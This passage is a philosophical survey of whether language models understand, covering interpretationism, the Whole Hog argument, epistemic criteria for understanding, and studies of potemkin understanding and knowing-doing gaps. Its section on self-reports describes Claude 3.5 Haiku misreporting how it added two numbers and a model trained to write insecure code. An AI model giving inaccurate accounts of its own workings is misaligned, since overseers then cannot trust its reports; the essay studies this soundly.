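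Leighton's main distinction is between responsiveness to norms and ownership of them. A system is responsive if it keeps track of what has been said, adjusts and repairs mistakes in ways that keep the conversation working. It owns its claims if it treats them as commitments for which others can hold it to account. Leighton thinks that language models are responsive and don't own their claims, and that responsiveness is enough for genuine participation. (Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett offer a different route to crediting models with understanding, through how well others can make sense of what they do.)

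The distinction helps when someone has a practical purpose. A householder deciding whether to rely on a chatbot for plumbing advice should care whether it changes its advice when she mentions the ceramic discs. If she wants to know who will pay for a flooded kitchen, she needs to find somebody who owns the claim. But irenic pragmatism is less neutral than Leighton hopes. On Brandom's theory, the whole game consists of commitments, so a player who never takes one on hasn't made any move. Inferentialists who follow Brandom will therefore regard ownership as part of the common core, and Leighton has left it out.

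## The case that language models already understand

People often work out what a stranger means by considering what she probably thinks and wants, and many now do the same with language models. A shopkeeper watching an AI agent repair her sales program may say that it thinks the dates are wrong and is trying to include the last day. The most direct case for machine understanding is that such descriptions are true, for much the same reasons that similar descriptions of people are true.

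### Interpretationism

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and understanding if the best interpretation of its behaviour includes them. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett developed the two best-known versions.

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson asks how someone could come to understand a speaker whose language she doesn't know at all. She can observe that Kurt accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. But what Kurt accepts depends both on what his words mean and on what he believes. If he accepts the sentence on a dry day, he may be wrong about the weather, or the sentence may mean something else. To start, she has to assume that he is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings. Davidson calls this the principle of charity. She needs it because if she interpreted almost everything Kurt said as false or absurd, she would have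 no reason to think he was saying anything. She then works out his meanings and beliefs together, and revises both as he says more.

Suppose the shopkeeper has never heard the phrase "fencepost error", and the agent writes that her program contains one. She notices that it uses the phrase only for programs that count one too many or one too few, and that it then changes a limit by one. She can conclude that the phrase means a count that is off by one, and that the agent believes her program makes this mistake. If the agent had also used the phrase for misspelt names, this interpretation would have failed and she would have had to try another.

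This method works less well for the text-only model, because the model and the householder share no surroundings. In a 1990 essay on Turing's test, Davidson objected that the examiner sees only typed words and not how they are connected with things. A follower of Davidson who wants to credit a text-only model with understanding must therefore also explain how its words refer to things.

Dennett asks instead how we predict what a system will do. We can take the physical stance and calculate from its physical make-up, or the design stance and rely on what its makers built it to do. Or we can take the intentional stance, attributing beliefs and desires to it and expecting it to act sensibly on them. *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (Van Dijk, 2025) illustrates the intentional stance with someone running towards a bus stop. If we assume she wants to catch the bus, we can predict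 that she will wave to the driver.

Predicting the agent's next move from the physical stance is impractical because it would require billions of calculations by hand. From the design stance, we can say that the agent predicts the next token, which is true but doesn't help the shopkeeper predict what will happen to her total. From the intentional stance, she can make a definite forecast. Suppose a comment in the file wrongly states that the shop closes on the last day of each month. If the agent believes the comment, she can expect it to leave the total alone or ask about it, and to fix the total once she says the comment is out of date.

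Dennett thinks that if we can reliably predict a system's behavior by attributing beliefs to it, there is no further fact about whether it really has them. His critics complain that this makes belief too easy to attribute, because we can also say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. Dennett accepts that a thermostat is a very simple case, but attributing wants to it tells us nothing we couldn't learn from its wiring.

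Block's machine is a harder case because the intentional stance would predict its replies as well as a person's, although the machine only looks them up in a list. Dennett answers that no such machine could exist. That is true, but if the theory holds only because the machine is impossible, then good predictions look more like strong evidence of understanding than like what understanding consists in.

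### The Whole Hog argument

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with human beings. They claim only that behaviour is evidence, but they draw a bolder conclusion from it than most interpretationists would.

Their first premise is an observation. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you. If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and you reply that Gareth Evans did, it accepts the correction. Their second premise is that mental features come in a network, so that having one is good evidence of having others:

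1. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
2. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and therefore believes them.
3. Answering a question is an action, and actions have intentions behind them.
4. Anything with intentions has goals, and anything that chooses actions to reach its goals can reason.

By these steps, an agent that answers questions about the missing day has goals, some ability to reason and beliefs about the program. The argument uses no theory of the mind and no facts about how the network works. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever adapted theories of reference to show how an AI system's words could be about things. They now think this was the wrong place to start. We are far surer that people can talk about Paris than of any theory that explains how, and Cappelen and Dever hold that the same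 is true of ChatGPT.

They use a murder case to explain why the Chinese room doesn't worry them. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the mere possibility that he is innocent doesn't weaken the evidence against him. Likewise, thought experiments like the Chinese room show only that good conversation could mislead us about understanding, which we already knew. To weaken the evidence, a sceptic must identify something the room lacks, show that understanding requires it, and show that language models lack it. Searle's appeal to the unspecified causal powers of a brain doesn't do this.

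The argument depends on the first premise, which Cappelen and Dever defend by claiming that people are superb at detecting minds. Hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a mindless object, and Cappelen and Dever would put our success rate well above 99%. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to produce canned replies, fooled some people, but not for long. In one transcript, a vice-president who didn't know he was talking to ELIZA called the exchange ridiculous after the chatbot's first four sentences.

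This record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because until a few years ago only humans could keep up a long conversation, so nobody's ability to detect minds had faced a serious test. A hunter may be almost perfect at recognising ducks until somebody puts out decoys, and language models may mislead us in a similar way, since developers train them on human writing to produce text like it. Cappelen and Dever consider the worry that we detect people and not minds. They answer that we readily attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction, but that doesn't show that we would be right about such creatures if we met them. A more convincing reply would be that decoys don't survive a closer look, whereas hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT, often at length. However, if what the models lacked were something like experience, a closer look at the conversation might never reveal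 that.

The second premise has a weakness too. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who accepts that Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the answer. They object that this makes Claude's success an unexplained fluke. But a pocket calculator's correct sums aren't flukes, and we can explain them without saying that it knows anything. Linking all these mental states is also risky, as they admit, because if models lack one, the case for the others fails too. A critic who showed that models have no goals could use those links to deny that they understand questions. Someone who claims only that models understand some explanations is less vulnerable to this argument.

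### Arguments from what models lack

Many objections to machine understanding have the same form: a model can't have some feature because it lacks something the feature requires. For example, the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that language models can't assert anything, because nothing is bad for them and so nobody can sanction them for a false claim. A defender can reply that the missing thing isn't necessary, ideally by pointing to people who do without it, or that the model does have it, perhaps in an unfamiliar form. Cappelen and Dever call this exchange a "Game of Lacks".

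They use both replies against an argument from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan:

1. A system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately in the light of evidence from the world.
2. A language model can't do this.
3. So a language model has no beliefs about the world.

Against the first premise, they point out that many people are dogmatic and update their beliefs badly, yet still have beliefs. This isn't convincing, because Shanahan requires only the ability to update beliefs, and even someone who ignores all evidence about politics will notice that it has started to rain.

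Their reply to the second premise is better. A user tells ChatGPT that a bag holds 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that he has picked one at random. ChatGPT puts its confidence that the marble is red at 99.9%. When he adds that the marble is small, it lowers this to 0% and rates blue as very likely. Shanahan might object that the model has responded only to more text, not to marbles. Cappelen and Dever answer that being told something is a way of encountering facts. The model's contact with the marbles is indirect because it depends on what the user types, but ours is indirect too because it depends on our eyes and nerves.

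Someone who doubts what she sees can still put her hand in the bag, while a text-only model has only what the user tells it. This difference matters when the model gives advice about a tap it can't inspect, but much less for the agent. If the shopkeeper insists that March's total is right, the agent can run the program and compare the result with the daily figures.

Cappelen and Dever also turn these arguments around. Suppose there is overwhelming evidence that Smith shot Jones, and a sceptic objects that Smith doesn't own a gun. If the sceptic's only evidence is that most people in the area don't own one, we should conclude that Smith does. In the same way, if understanding requires beliefs and models clearly understand, then models have beliefs. This argument works only if the evidence that models understand is stronger than the evidence that they lack what understanding requires, so it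 won't persuade anyone who doubts that they clearly understand. But critics still have to show that models lack these things rather than assume it.

### What epistemologists require

Philosophers who study knowledge and science developed most of their accounts of understanding with students and scientists in mind. Four of their criteria are useful here because they are specific enough to test.

Alison Hills describes understanding as "cognitive control". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives her example of someone who believes that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. This person may have accepted the belief on someone else's word, with only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. On Hills's account, to understand it she must be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw conclusions in new, similar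 cases. Similarly, someone who understands why a worn washer makes a tap drip should be able to work out why a toilet with a worn seal keeps running.

James Woodward holds that an explanation should answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Stephen Grimm applies this idea to understanding, comparing what a person grasps to a map of what depends on what, which she can use to anticipate the effects of a change. For example, water pressure affects how fast a tap drips, and the drip stains the basin. Raising the pressure will make the stain worse, but scrubbing off the stain won't slow the drip. Someone who had learned only that stains and drips go together couldn't tell which one causes the other.

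Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon by using a theory intelligible to them. One sign of this is that they can see roughly what follows from the theory without an exact calculation. For example, a physicist who knows the formula in EQUATION sees at once that doubling the time of a fall quadruples the distance. Intelligibility depends on the scientists' skills, so one generation may find a theory intelligible that another didn't.

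Daniel Wilkenfeld's criterion for understanding is compression. As Wei explains it in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026), someone who understands has a compact representation from which she can recover the relevant information, rather than a long list of separate facts. The lazy programmer needs a new correction every month, whereas the single explanation "the count stops one day early" covers all of them.

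Language models certainly compress. Suppose that a model has 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each, and that its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens of about 4 bytes each:

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

15 trillion × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes

The text takes up more than 400 times as much space as the model. This compression matters only if the model can recover useful information about the target, since a blurred photograph also takes up less space than a sharp one.

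| Criterion | Does it mention consciousness, a body or a community? | How to test a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hills's abilities | No | Explain one fault to it, then ask it to find and explain a similar fault in an unfamiliar program |
| Woodward's questions | No | Ask which changes would stop the drip and which wouldn't, including some that no leaflet covers |
| De Regt's intelligibility | A community, since scientists' skills help determine what is intelligible | Ask which way a result will move, without letting it calculate |
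| Wilkenfeld's compression | No | See whether it can state one short rule that corrects many wrong totals, including new ones |

Language models often do well on informal versions of these tests, at least for familiar subjects. People do worse than one might expect. The psychologist Frank Keil found that we often think we understand how a bicycle's pedals drive it forward when our explanations are quite wrong. Most cyclists would therefore not count as understanding bicycles under a very strict version of the tests. It seems better to treat understanding as a matter of degree, as Wei does. A child who says that the Earth orbits the Sun because of the Sun's gravity understands something about the orbit, but an astrophysicist understands it better.

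Being able to articulate something may be part of understanding it. Linda Zagzebski links understanding to being able to give reasons. Some people can tell a chick's sex without being able to say how, and we may still grant that they know it. It would be much odder to say that someone understands the American Civil War but can't explain anything about it. Grimm disagrees and thinks we can understand things we can't articulate. If Zagzebski is right, a model that explains taps well has met one condition for understanding them, but not necessarily the others.

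Philosophers also dispute whether understanding has to be true, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes strict, weak and moderate positions. Hills thinks that nobody understands why something happened if their explanation is false. Catherine Elgin thinks that useful falsehoods, which are common in science, can contribute to understanding. For example, EQUATION's formula leaves out the air, yet people learn a lot about falling from it. On the strict view, a model that wrongly blames a washer for a drip in a ceramic-disc tap doesn't understand why that tap drips. A plumber who makes the same mistake doesn't understand it either, but nobody concludes that she doesn't understand any taps.

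It is also unclear how much it matters where someone's grasp of a subject comes from. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every error in a history book into a truth, and holds that this reader could come to understand the subject. Duncan Pritchard requires a more reliable source, though he allows some luck in finding it. If Kvanvig is right, it hardly matters that a model picked up its explanations by learning to predict text. On Pritchard's view, anyone who claims that models understand must also show that this training reliably produces true explanations.

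The most serious objection to using these criteria is that the philosophers who proposed them were writing about people, and could take consciousness and a body for granted. That they didn't mention either doesn't show that understanding is possible without them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa also deny that understanding requires any abilities beyond those that knowledge requires. If they are right, a model may have to know things in order to understand them, which would reopen the dispute about whether models believe anything.

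A defender can answer that de Regt, at least, does address experience. He argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. That feeling is only one kind of experience, so his argument doesn't show that a system with no experience at all could understand. But if someone could explain, predict and stop a tap's drip without that feeling, critics who want to add consciousness to the requirements for understanding should say what it contributes to understanding the tap.

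### Representations without settled goals

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein, unlike Cappelen and Dever, start from existing theories of mental representation and check whether language models meet their conditions. According to these theories, inner states represent the world if they carry information about it, help to cause behaviour, support recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, or result from a process of selection. They use experiments on models' internal states to argue that models satisfy all five conditions.

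They are much less sure that models have beliefs and desires, which on nearly every theory also require stable dispositions to act. The answer depends on whether a model's outputs are consistent enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They find the way models play games suggestive but not decisive.

The sales program shows why this is hard to settle. An agent may work steadily towards the right total, but if the shopkeeper says she preferred the lower figure, it might keep the correct total or go back to the lower one. If a few words in the instructions could make it pursue the opposite result with equal skill, the goal seems to come from the instructions. Employees also do what others ask, but they usually have some aims that last from one job to the next.

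Unstable goals are a problem for interpretationists, because an interpretation of a model that has to change with every rewording of the prompt isn't a very good one. They are less of a problem for the claim that a model understands taps or programs, since a plumber who can't decide whether to fix a tap or replace it may still understand the tap perfectly well.

### Usefulness and projection

Van Dijk and three colleagues make a more modest case in a chapter they wrote together. They argue that we can't observe anyone's mental states directly, and that we attribute them to other people because doing so is useful. It lets us predict what people will do while ignoring much of the biological detail. Talking about what a language model "knows" or "confuses" can similarly help a user phrase a request, explain an error or judge whether to rely on an answer. For other tasks, such as landing a rover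 on Mars, physics is more useful than talk of mental states.

On this view, different communities can reasonably differ on whether to say that a model understands. A shopkeeper may find it helpful to say that the agent understands her program, while a neuroscientist may avoid the word because it fits poorly with what her field has learned about brains. This is a sensible account of when to talk about understanding, but it gives no reason to think that models really have it, and Van Dijk doesn't claim that they do. He also moves too quickly from the fact that we can't observe mental states to the conclusion that asking whether they are real misses the point. Biologists, for example, correctly inferred that viruses existed before anyone had seen one.

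Emily Bender and other critics hold that the meaning in a model's output comes from its readers, who interpret language automatically, as they see faces in clouds, and project their own understanding onto the text. Van Dijk replies that attributing understanding to a model can help us predict and explain what it does. Seeing a face in a cloud, by contrast, doesn't help anyone predict where the cloud will drift.

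The critics have a good answer to this. Someone who reads half of a man's diary can often predict the rest by asking what he believed and wanted. Her predictions succeed because the writer had beliefs, and she doesn't conclude that the diary understands anything. A language model's output also derives from what people with beliefs have written, so the intentional stance might work on it for the same reason.

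That explanation fits the advice about the tap quite well, because thousands of people have written about how to fix a worn washer. It fits the repair of the sales program less well. The agent responded to a fault that none of the people behind its training text ever saw, whereas a diary doesn't change when its reader mentions a new problem. Those people supplied the general methods, but they didn't find the missing day, so if finding it took understanding, that understanding can't all have been theirs.

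## Where correct explanation and correct performance come apart

An agent that finds the missing day in a sales program can usually also explain the error. Hills's account of understanding requires both abilities. But researchers have found models that explain something correctly and then fail to apply it, and models that succeed but explain their success incorrectly.

### Potemkins

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, then seemed to recognise that they didn't. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues call such cases potemkins, after the fake villages of the Russian legend, in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They hold that no human would give this combination of answers.

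Mancoridis and colleagues start their argument from exams, where a few questions can show whether a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks haiku lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. The researchers use the term "keystone" for a minimal set of questions that only people who understand the concept answer correctly.

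More formally, an interpretation f of a concept labels each relevant piece of text x, such as a definition or an example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set S such that:

if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with the correct interpretation, f*, on every question in the test set S but disagrees with it somewhere outside S. Suppose people take a haiku to be a 5-7-5 poem, a 5-8-5 poem or any poem of three lines. Asking how many syllables each line has is then enough to tell who understands. But a model might answer "5, 7 and 5" and still accept a 5-8-5 poem as a haiku. The question doesn't detect this misunderstanding because no person in the example has it. Chen and colleagues had a similar worry about GPT-4's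 score on the bar exam.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. They used definitions as keystones, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- In classification, it said whether an example fitted the concept, such as whether two words were a slant rhyme (a near rhyme).
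- In generation, it produced an example that met extra conditions. One prompt asked for an example about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity".
- In editing, it changed an example so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it, for instance by completing a haiku with a part missing.

Mancoridis and colleagues report a "potemkin rate", the proportion of questions that a model got wrong about concepts it had defined correctly. They doubled the classification rates so that a score of 1 matches guessing, because guessing would get half of those questions right. They didn't double the rates for the other two tasks. The table gives the classification rates without the doubling, so every figure is the percentage of wrong answers.

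| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The models in the study got a little over a quarter of the classification questions wrong, though a hurried reader might take the overall classification rate of 0.55 to mean that they got most of them wrong.

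Some of these errors are weak evidence of misunderstanding. The models did worst at classifying psychological biases, where they got between 31% and 41% wrong. Three psychologists set the correct answers by majority vote, judging whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias such as "naive cynicism". Sensible people can disagree about that, so some of the models' errors may be disagreements of this kind.

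The generation tasks in game theory raise a different problem, because a model could understand the concept and still fail them. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every one they attempted. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. To show that it could use this idea, a model had to fill in a three-by-three table of payoffs so that it had a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. An economics student who understands the idea could make a mistake on this task. The ABAB example is harder to explain away, although it depends on sound, which a text-only model has only indirect information about.

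### Incoherence

A model might have a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept, like the person with the 5-8-5 haikus, or it might have no consistent idea of it at all. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then asked each model, in a separate query, whether its own output was an example of the concept. They again doubled the rates of disagreement. Without the doubling, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time.

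The differences between models are more informative than the average. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 52% of game theory cases, no better than chance. But o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, contradicted itself in only 1.5% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, did so in 2%, compared with 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3. The problem with GPT-4o's grasp of these concepts is therefore not common to all language models.

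Another test used questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and write versions of those answers with a subtle error added. The same model then graded the answers. On average, the grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time, and o3-mini did no better.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound on the potemkin rate, because a model might also approve its own wrong answers. But they assume that every mismatch reveals a misunderstanding of the concept. A mismatch could also occur because the model failed to insert a real error, or because it followed too strictly the instruction to accept only answers that were "completely correct". That might explain why o3-mini was so consistent about its own examples but did badly here.

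### Whether people do the same

The claim that no human would behave like this is the weakest part of the study. Critics have pointed out that the study has no human baseline, because nobody gave the same tasks to people who could define the concepts. It offers only selected examples of mistakes that it claims people who understand the concept wouldn't make.

A correct definition doesn't always show understanding in people either, because students memorise definitions they can't use. Many physics students can recite Newton's third law, that two bodies push on each other equally, and then say that in a crash a lorry hits a car harder than the car hits the lorry. Ryle describes a chess player who could recite every maxim and still play stupidly.

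Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this by adding correct classifications to the keystone. Models that passed the larger keystone did only modestly better on further examples, so a few more right answers wouldn't have made the tests much more reliable for these models. But this doesn't show how people would have done. Most people who can define a slant rhyme can presumably recognise one, so the gap is probably wider in the models than in people, though we don't know by how much.

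Nobody appears to have repeated the study on models from 2026. The nearest recent evidence comes from tests of how well models apply written rules. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) used an invented law on certifying spacecraft, in which exceptions had their own exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, decided 61 of 68 cases correctly (89.7%). Frontier models got all 43 cases right on rules about English-language requirements for immigrants, which offer several routes to eligibility but have no such chains of exceptions. These models apply rules well and make their mistakes where the rules are intricate, as many people would.

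### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also answer correctly while misunderstanding the task. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models for an answer and the rule behind it, and scored the two separately. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

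In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. The colours had numbers only because the researchers had to turn the pictures into text. Beger and colleagues classed Gemini's rule as correct but unintended because it fitted all the demonstrations, even though it gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

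Wittgenstein's pupil, who wrote 1004 after 1000, had also followed a rule that fitted every earlier case. In another of the puzzles, which shows a stack of overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by finding the colour that filled the smallest share of the area around it. This worked on every one of the puzzle's test grids, but it would fail if the bottom shape were densely filled.

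OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles when it received them as text and could run Python code. People who saw them as pictures solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The researchers couldn't classify 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers, and leaving those out raises the human figure to about 9%, still about a third of o3's.

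When o3 received the puzzles as images, the mismatch was mostly in the opposite direction. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Beger and colleagues report.

| o3's result | Puzzles as text | Puzzles as images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer, intended rule | 264 | 98 |
| Right answer, another rule | 99 | 42 |
| Wrong answer, intended rule | 11 | 94 |
| Wrong answer, another rule or an unclear one | 106 | 246 |

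Judging o3 only by its answers would overrate its grasp of the concepts in the first column and underrate it in the second. The 94 cases don't look much like potemkins, though. About half of o3's image results contained a visual error, such as a grid of the wrong size, so o3 may have known what to do and still given the wrong answer.

It's also unclear how much the 99 cases count against o3. Nobody has tested whether people would also use number tricks if they saw the puzzles as rows of digits. An unintended rule can still be a good one, and the puzzles didn't specify which concept their designers had in mind. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran three models three times on 48 puzzles, the rule fell into the same class every time in only about 55% of cases.

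A small follow-up suggests that the digits matter. The researchers replaced them with symbols such as "?" and "&", leaving each puzzle otherwise unchanged. On ARC-AGI-1, the harder set of puzzles on which ConceptARC is based, GPT-5.2's scores in two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. Later models may well score higher, but the score alone wouldn't show which rules they had used.

### Saying what to do and doing something else

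In these puzzles, the rule and the answer at least tended to match, but models can also state a good strategy and then not follow it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this "knowing-doing gap" in tic-tac-toe and in bandit tasks, where a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. A good player tries the options enough times to compare them. The models tended to settle too early on the option with the best payoff so far, and they failed to act effectively on knowledge they had.

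*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) measured a similar gap in a game based on Harold Hotelling's model of competition, in which sellers choose their locations. Across 135 judgements, GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy about 27% of the time and carried it out once. GPT-5-mini described it about as often but carried it out in 15% of cases.

In one condition, GPT-5-mini's two rates were both 25.9%, and the paper concludes that the gap had closed, but its table lists a gap of 14.8%. The most likely explanation is that the table counts cases in which the model described the right strategy but didn't follow it. If so, the model took the right action but gave the wrong description in an equal number of cases, and the equal rates hide both kinds of failure. Both models are small and usually couldn't describe the right strategy.

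*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes the gap to the architecture. It argues that models learn to explain and execute procedures along separate, uncoordinated pathways, so a model can flawlessly explain how to compare two decimals and then compare them wrongly. But Schmied and colleagues narrowed the gap in their tasks by using rewards to train models further on their own written reasoning, which changes a model's weights but not its architecture. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), which tested agents in the video game Minecraft, also reports that the gap in applying knowledge is "rapidly shrinking for frontier models". The agents had more trouble identifying what they needed to find out than applying what they knew. They also did better with notes that stated the conditions under which a claim held, just as Ryle's chess player needed to know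 when his maxims applied.

A tool can take over all of the execution. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) cites experiments in which a model proposed a rule and ordinary software applied it, which lets researchers tell a bad rule from a good rule badly applied. It also cites work that separates finding an error from correcting one that somebody has pointed out. If the shopkeeper tells the agent which line of her program stops a day early, the agent's repair is evidence only that it can correct an error it has been shown.

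People also sometimes act against what they know. A smoker who lights up while explaining the risks of smoking still understands those risks, and her craving explains why she smokes anyway. No similar explanation is obvious when a model picks the wrong slot machine against its own advice, so its mistake is stronger evidence than hers of a failure to fully understand.

### Gaps in both directions

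Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that the kind of gap between a model's explanations and its performance depends on how much the model can observe. He calls an explanation coherent if it is internally consistent, and grounded if the cause it names matches the changes researchers can measure. He defines competence as choosing actions that work. He links grounding to Ryle's "knowing that" and competence to "knowing how."

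In one study, language models chose settings for a compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions, and for training a neural network. In the compiler task, where much of what affects the result is hidden, the models' actions succeeded more often than their explanations were correct, by 31 percentage points. In the neural network task, where the measurements reveal more, their explanations were correct more often than their actions succeeded, by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader couldn't have told from the prose which kind of failure had occurred.

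Chacón Sartori defines the gap in what someone can observe as:

gap = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the true causes, measured in bits, and I(O; C) is how much of it the observations remove. Suppose a tap leak has four equally likely causes, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If two of them make water drip from the spout and the other two make it seep out around the handle, seeing where the water comes from removes 1 bit. The gap is then 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and the householder can't work out by reasoning alone which of the two remaining causes is responsible.

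Two jobs aren't enough to establish a pattern, and they differ in more than what a model can observe. Chacón Sartori doesn't claim that observability causes the reversal. The total difference is 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 91. The measure of grounding may also favour the second job, because even a true explanation has fewer measurements to match where little is visible.

People, too, can do something well while explaining it wrongly, or explain it correctly without being able to do it. Many cooks make excellent steak while believing, wrongly, that searing it seals in the juices. A doctor can diagnose a disease correctly but be unable to cure it, and we don't conclude that she doesn't understand the disease. Chacón Sartori makes a more useful proposal, that understanding also requires a "basing relation", meaning that the system acts as it does because of the explanation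 it gives. Neither succeeding at a task nor explaining it correctly shows that this relation holds.

### Models' reports about themselves

A model can describe a habit it learned in training even if nobody taught it the description. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples that always chose a risky option over a safe one but never described this as risk-seeking. Afterwards the model described its own attitude to risk with words such as "bold". A model they trained to write code with security flaws described its code as insecure.

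This is close to the reverse of a potemkin, because the behaviour came first and the correct description followed. It may not involve anything like self-examination, since training could have strengthened a general tendency towards boldness that affects both the model's choices and its descriptions of itself. Still, the descriptions were accurate, and the model hadn't copied them from its new training examples.

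A model can reach a correct answer and misreport how it did so. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the approximate sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

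This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add by predicting the answers to sums. It correctly explained a method that a child could use, but that was not the method it had just used itself. Explaining a task and reporting one's own method are different abilities, and failing at the second doesn't show that the model misunderstands addition.

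People often fail to explain their own choices correctly too. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with common beliefs about why anyone would make them, much as the model gave the textbook account of addition.

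### What the accounts of understanding make of the gaps

For Searle, gaps between explanation and performance don't matter much, because a program that closed them all would still only be handling symbols. They aren't a problem for theories of reference either, since people who are badly wrong about elms can still refer to them. If anything, GPT-4o can be wrong about rhymes only if its words refer to rhymes.

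Supporters of embodied cognition can explain some of the failures. Rhyme depends on hearing, and o3 did much worse with images than with text. They have less to say about payoff tables, which have no particular sound or feel. Heidegger's followers wouldn't expect skilled performance and explanation always to go together, because on their view skill comes first and needs no theory. They would also see something like his "idle talk" in a model that defines concepts it can't use. But they think a model has no world, so they wouldn't credit it with understanding even if its words and actions always agreed.

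Potemkins count most heavily against understanding on an inferentialist account. Someone who says that a haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables has committed herself to rejecting a 5-8-5 poem as a haiku. If she accepts it anyway, she hasn't mastered the inferences that give "haiku" its meaning. Brandom's scorekeepers would also consider how she responds when somebody points out the inconsistency. GPT-4o's apparent recognition that its lines didn't rhyme would be some evidence of mastery if it then corrected them. Sambrotta would probably say that the model had no commitment to break.

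Interpretationists need a model's answers to be consistent enough to interpret. It is hard to say what GPT-4o believed about concepts on which it contradicted itself a third of the time, and much easier to say what o3-mini believed. The gaps also weaken the Whole Hog argument's inference from reliable answers to knowledge of the topic, because a model's answers to one kind of question are a poor guide to its answers to another kind. Cappelen and Dever could reply that people's mental states are loosely connected too.

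On an ability-based account, the models in these studies partly understood the concepts, because they could define them and often use them. On this account, using a rule that fits only the examples at hand counts against a system, because the rule will fail in new cases. Misreporting how it added two numbers doesn't count against a system unless self-knowledge is one of the relevant abilities.

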